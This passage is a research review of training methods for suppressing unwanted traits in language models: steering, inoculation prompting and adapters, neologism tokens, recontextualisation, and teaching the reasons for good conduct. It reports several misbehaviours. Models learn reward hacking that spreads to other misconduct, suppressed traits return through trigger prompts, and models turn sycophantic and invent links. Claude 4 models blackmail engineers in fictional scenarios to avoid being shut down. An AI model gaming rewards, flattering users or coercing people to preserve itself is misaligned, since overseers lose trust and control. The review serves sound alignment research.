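Bhalla and colleagues first tested their framework on traits they had deliberately added to the training data. To make the data favour a particular trait, they rewrote 5 per cent of the example answers used to train Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the answer pairs for 5 per cent of the prompts in its preference data. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to standard test questions.

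Steering, inoculation prompting and correcting the reward all substantially reduced the traits during preference training, though to varying degrees. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for the broader traits, probably because a trait like overconfidence doesn't depend on any particular word.

The researchers in this test knew what to suppress, but with real data someone first has to find out what the data teach. Bhalla and colleagues examined about 260,000 pairs of answers from Dolci, a public preference dataset. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active together, then looked for groups that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Their predictions of what would change in training explained 90 per cent of the variance in the changes they later measured. For behaviours tied to one kind of prompt, the figure was 58 per cent.

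Parts of Dolci rewarded complying with harmful requests, and models became easier to misuse after training on Dolci. Other parts rewarded going along with users' speculative physics or adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Almost all the links the trained model produced were invented.

The researchers then tried to stop the model learning each habit. They began with formatting (bold type, tables, emojis, dashes and horizontal rules), because a simple text search can measure it. Correcting the reward and filtering tokens worked best, and both mostly preserved accuracy on other tasks. But targeting one habit usually reduced the others too. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective, though they removed less of the targeted habit.

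For harmful requests, correcting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals without also making models refuse more harmless requests. It was tested on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement and was left out of the published comparison. The first version of steering pushed the model towards refusal while it processed the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests, and the finished model responded less to the refusal direction than before. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals, and because the edit accounted for them, training put less pressure on the model to make refusals unlikely.

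The methods had least success with behaviours that depend on the subject. The best method reduced questionable fan fiction, invented links, flattery about physics and the ability to recognise test questions, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan-fiction examples from the preference data did not fully solve that problem either, perhaps because an earlier training stage had contained many more. General sycophancy barely changed even under a strong correction. The model was already sycophantic before preference training, and the data contained few clear examples that a correction could act on.

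### Words against edits in nine tests

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of instructions with internal edits in *Inoculation Adapters*. Their nine tests covered models from five families, and each used training data with one trait to keep and one to suppress. In one test, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned. Without a trait to keep, a method that stopped all learning would pass the test.

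They also introduced the inoculation adapter, a small set of added LoRA-style weights that supplies the unwanted trait.

1. The trainer trains the adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They can come from a different subject.
2. The adapter stays attached and frozen while a second adapter trains on the real data.
3. The trainer discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

| Method | Average result over the nine tests | Three tests in which no prompt could elicit the trait |
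|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Kept the wanted trait well, suppressed the unwanted one less | Among the worst |
| Preventative steering | Suppressed more, kept less | Worked in two |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Behind both | Slightly better than prompting |
| Inoculation adapter | Suppressed most, kept less than prompting or steering | Worked in all three |

Neither instructions nor internal edits were clearly better overall. Methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait usually lost more of the wanted one, and results varied widely between tests. The confidence intervals for the averages across tests were too wide for Riché and colleagues to say how much better their adapters were than the best alternatives. Their version of concept ablation also differed from the original, because they took the directions from the inoculation adapter. However, they gave prompting and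 steering an advantage by choosing the best of three variants in each of the four tests on emergent misalignment, while the basic adapter was their first attempt.

The instruction and the adapter differed most clearly when the instruction couldn't produce the trait. In one test, researchers trained a model on French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter further along the alphabet than the one before, so "oui" becomes "vcr". They wanted the model to learn the French but not the cipher. The original model couldn't write the cipher when told to, so the instruction didn't help, and the model learned the cipher from the data. With an adapter that could already write the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in this training.

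Similarly, inoculation prompting failed to stop a model from learning hate speech from the data, because the model had been trained to refuse hate speech and kept refusing when an instruction asked for it. In the third test, a model without assistant training followed instructions too unreliably for prompting to help, and only the adapters partly suppressed its sycophancy.

An adapter could also work simply by disturbing training. Riché and colleagues tested this by attaching one with random weights, which made almost no difference. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, though much less than the right adapter did, and it also reduced the wanted trait. Part of what the model learned apparently depended on the adapter being present.

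### How a suppressed trait comes back

Inoculation prompting has a more serious version of the same problem. The model learns to show the trait when the instruction is present, and prompts that only resemble the instruction can then trigger it. Riché and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt that don't ask for bad behaviour.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice." |
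| Same structure | "You give thorough safe sports advice." |
| Shared keyword | A safety inspector who assesses whether a neighbourhood is dangerous for cyclists |
| Same subject | A shop assistant who helps customers choose sports equipment |

After inoculation prompting, each of these kinds of prompt could bring back the unwanted trait. This is a problem for developers, because a company that sells sports equipment might well write such a system prompt. The basic adapter created no new triggers of this kind in three tests. An automated search found none either, which the researchers call weak evidence that none exist. Versions with a trainable gate, which can turn the adapter down for some tokens, kept more of the wanted trait, but the version that kept the most also had several visible triggers. After any of these methods, the model could still show the unwanted trait when asked for it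 directly.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to keep the advantages of an instruction while making it impossible to type. They added a new token to a frozen model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then used the token as the whole instruction during fine-tuning and deleted it from the finished model.

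The researchers compared the new-token method with a form of inoculation prompting that mixes in clean examples. After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless sports advice with inoculation prompting, typing the English instruction or a close variant made 32 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Training with the new token instead brought the figure down to 0.1 per cent. But the trait returned when the researchers put the token back, so the training had hidden the trait without removing it. The new-token method also failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the wanted trait.

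Africa and Holmes also ran the inoculation adapter on the sports data. It made the English instruction less effective on two of the three models but erased the wanted trait, a habit of including historical background. Riché and colleagues had found that their adapter kept less of the wanted trait than prompting did, but the loss was less severe, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the task.

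### Inoculation against reward hacking

The best-known result for inoculation prompting comes from Anthropic. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning on the kind of programming tasks the company trains its models on. Their instruction presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but according to Riché and colleagues, the instruction cut emergent misalignment, the spread of hacking to other misconduct, by 75 to 90 per cent. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

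Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in their programming tasks. When the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that never learned to cheat. However, they cite another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit.

The evidence is mixed on whether inoculation prompting prevents the hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated almost every time when an instruction pointed to a loophole in an arithmetic task, and hardly ever once the researchers removed the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a worse result on programming tasks. After inoculation prompting, the model still hacked between 23 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the system prompt, and it lost most of the accuracy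 it would otherwise have gained from reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes also cite work by Wong, Engels and Nanda in which the method protected only partly against reward hacking.

In reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning on fixed examples, the model writes its own training data. An instruction that makes cheating seem acceptable can therefore lead it to cheat more often, and training then reinforces those attempts. A variant called recontextualisation addresses this by having the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then swapping in a prompt that permits it before updating the weights.

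### Teaching the reasons

Inoculation changes how a model learns from flawed data. A trainer can also write better data that explains why some conduct is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant turned down a chance to misbehave. The scenarios were similar to those in three tests of misconduct, but the model's average rate of misconduct on those tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example but discussed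 its ethical reasons more often, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, which keeps an instruction to behave badly in place during training so that the model doesn't learn the bad conduct as a habit. This method uses an instruction to behave well and removes it before training, so that the model learns to behave that way unaided, as in self-distillation. The researchers also combined the two ideas by putting an instruction to be ruthless in front of highly principled answers during training, which lowered the rate of misconduct further. In terms of the formula, the instruction had made bad conduct more likely than it was in the data, so the weights had to change further in the other direction.

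Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, which were quite unlike the tests, also worked. Three million tokens of them matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model did better on a broader check of its conduct. Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the answer to fit. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting resembles ILF, with the constitution in place of a comment.

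Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In tests with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

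Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded by trying many versions of the data and keeping the best, which may explain why they are more optimistic than Lindsey about what such training can do.

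Jose and Stastny found a case in which written reasons backfired. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and held to this view in debate, so an interviewer would have concluded that the lesson had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misconduct tests, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without reading the documents.

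Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but struggle to replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. When their documents tied reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, the models that learned to hack adopted those opinions. Anthropic's results do not fit this explanation neatly, because Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction had already taught their models to expect badly behaved AIs, and the stories still helped. One difference is that Llama spent its later training cheating, whereas Anthropic's models trained on ordinary chat transcripts after the stories.
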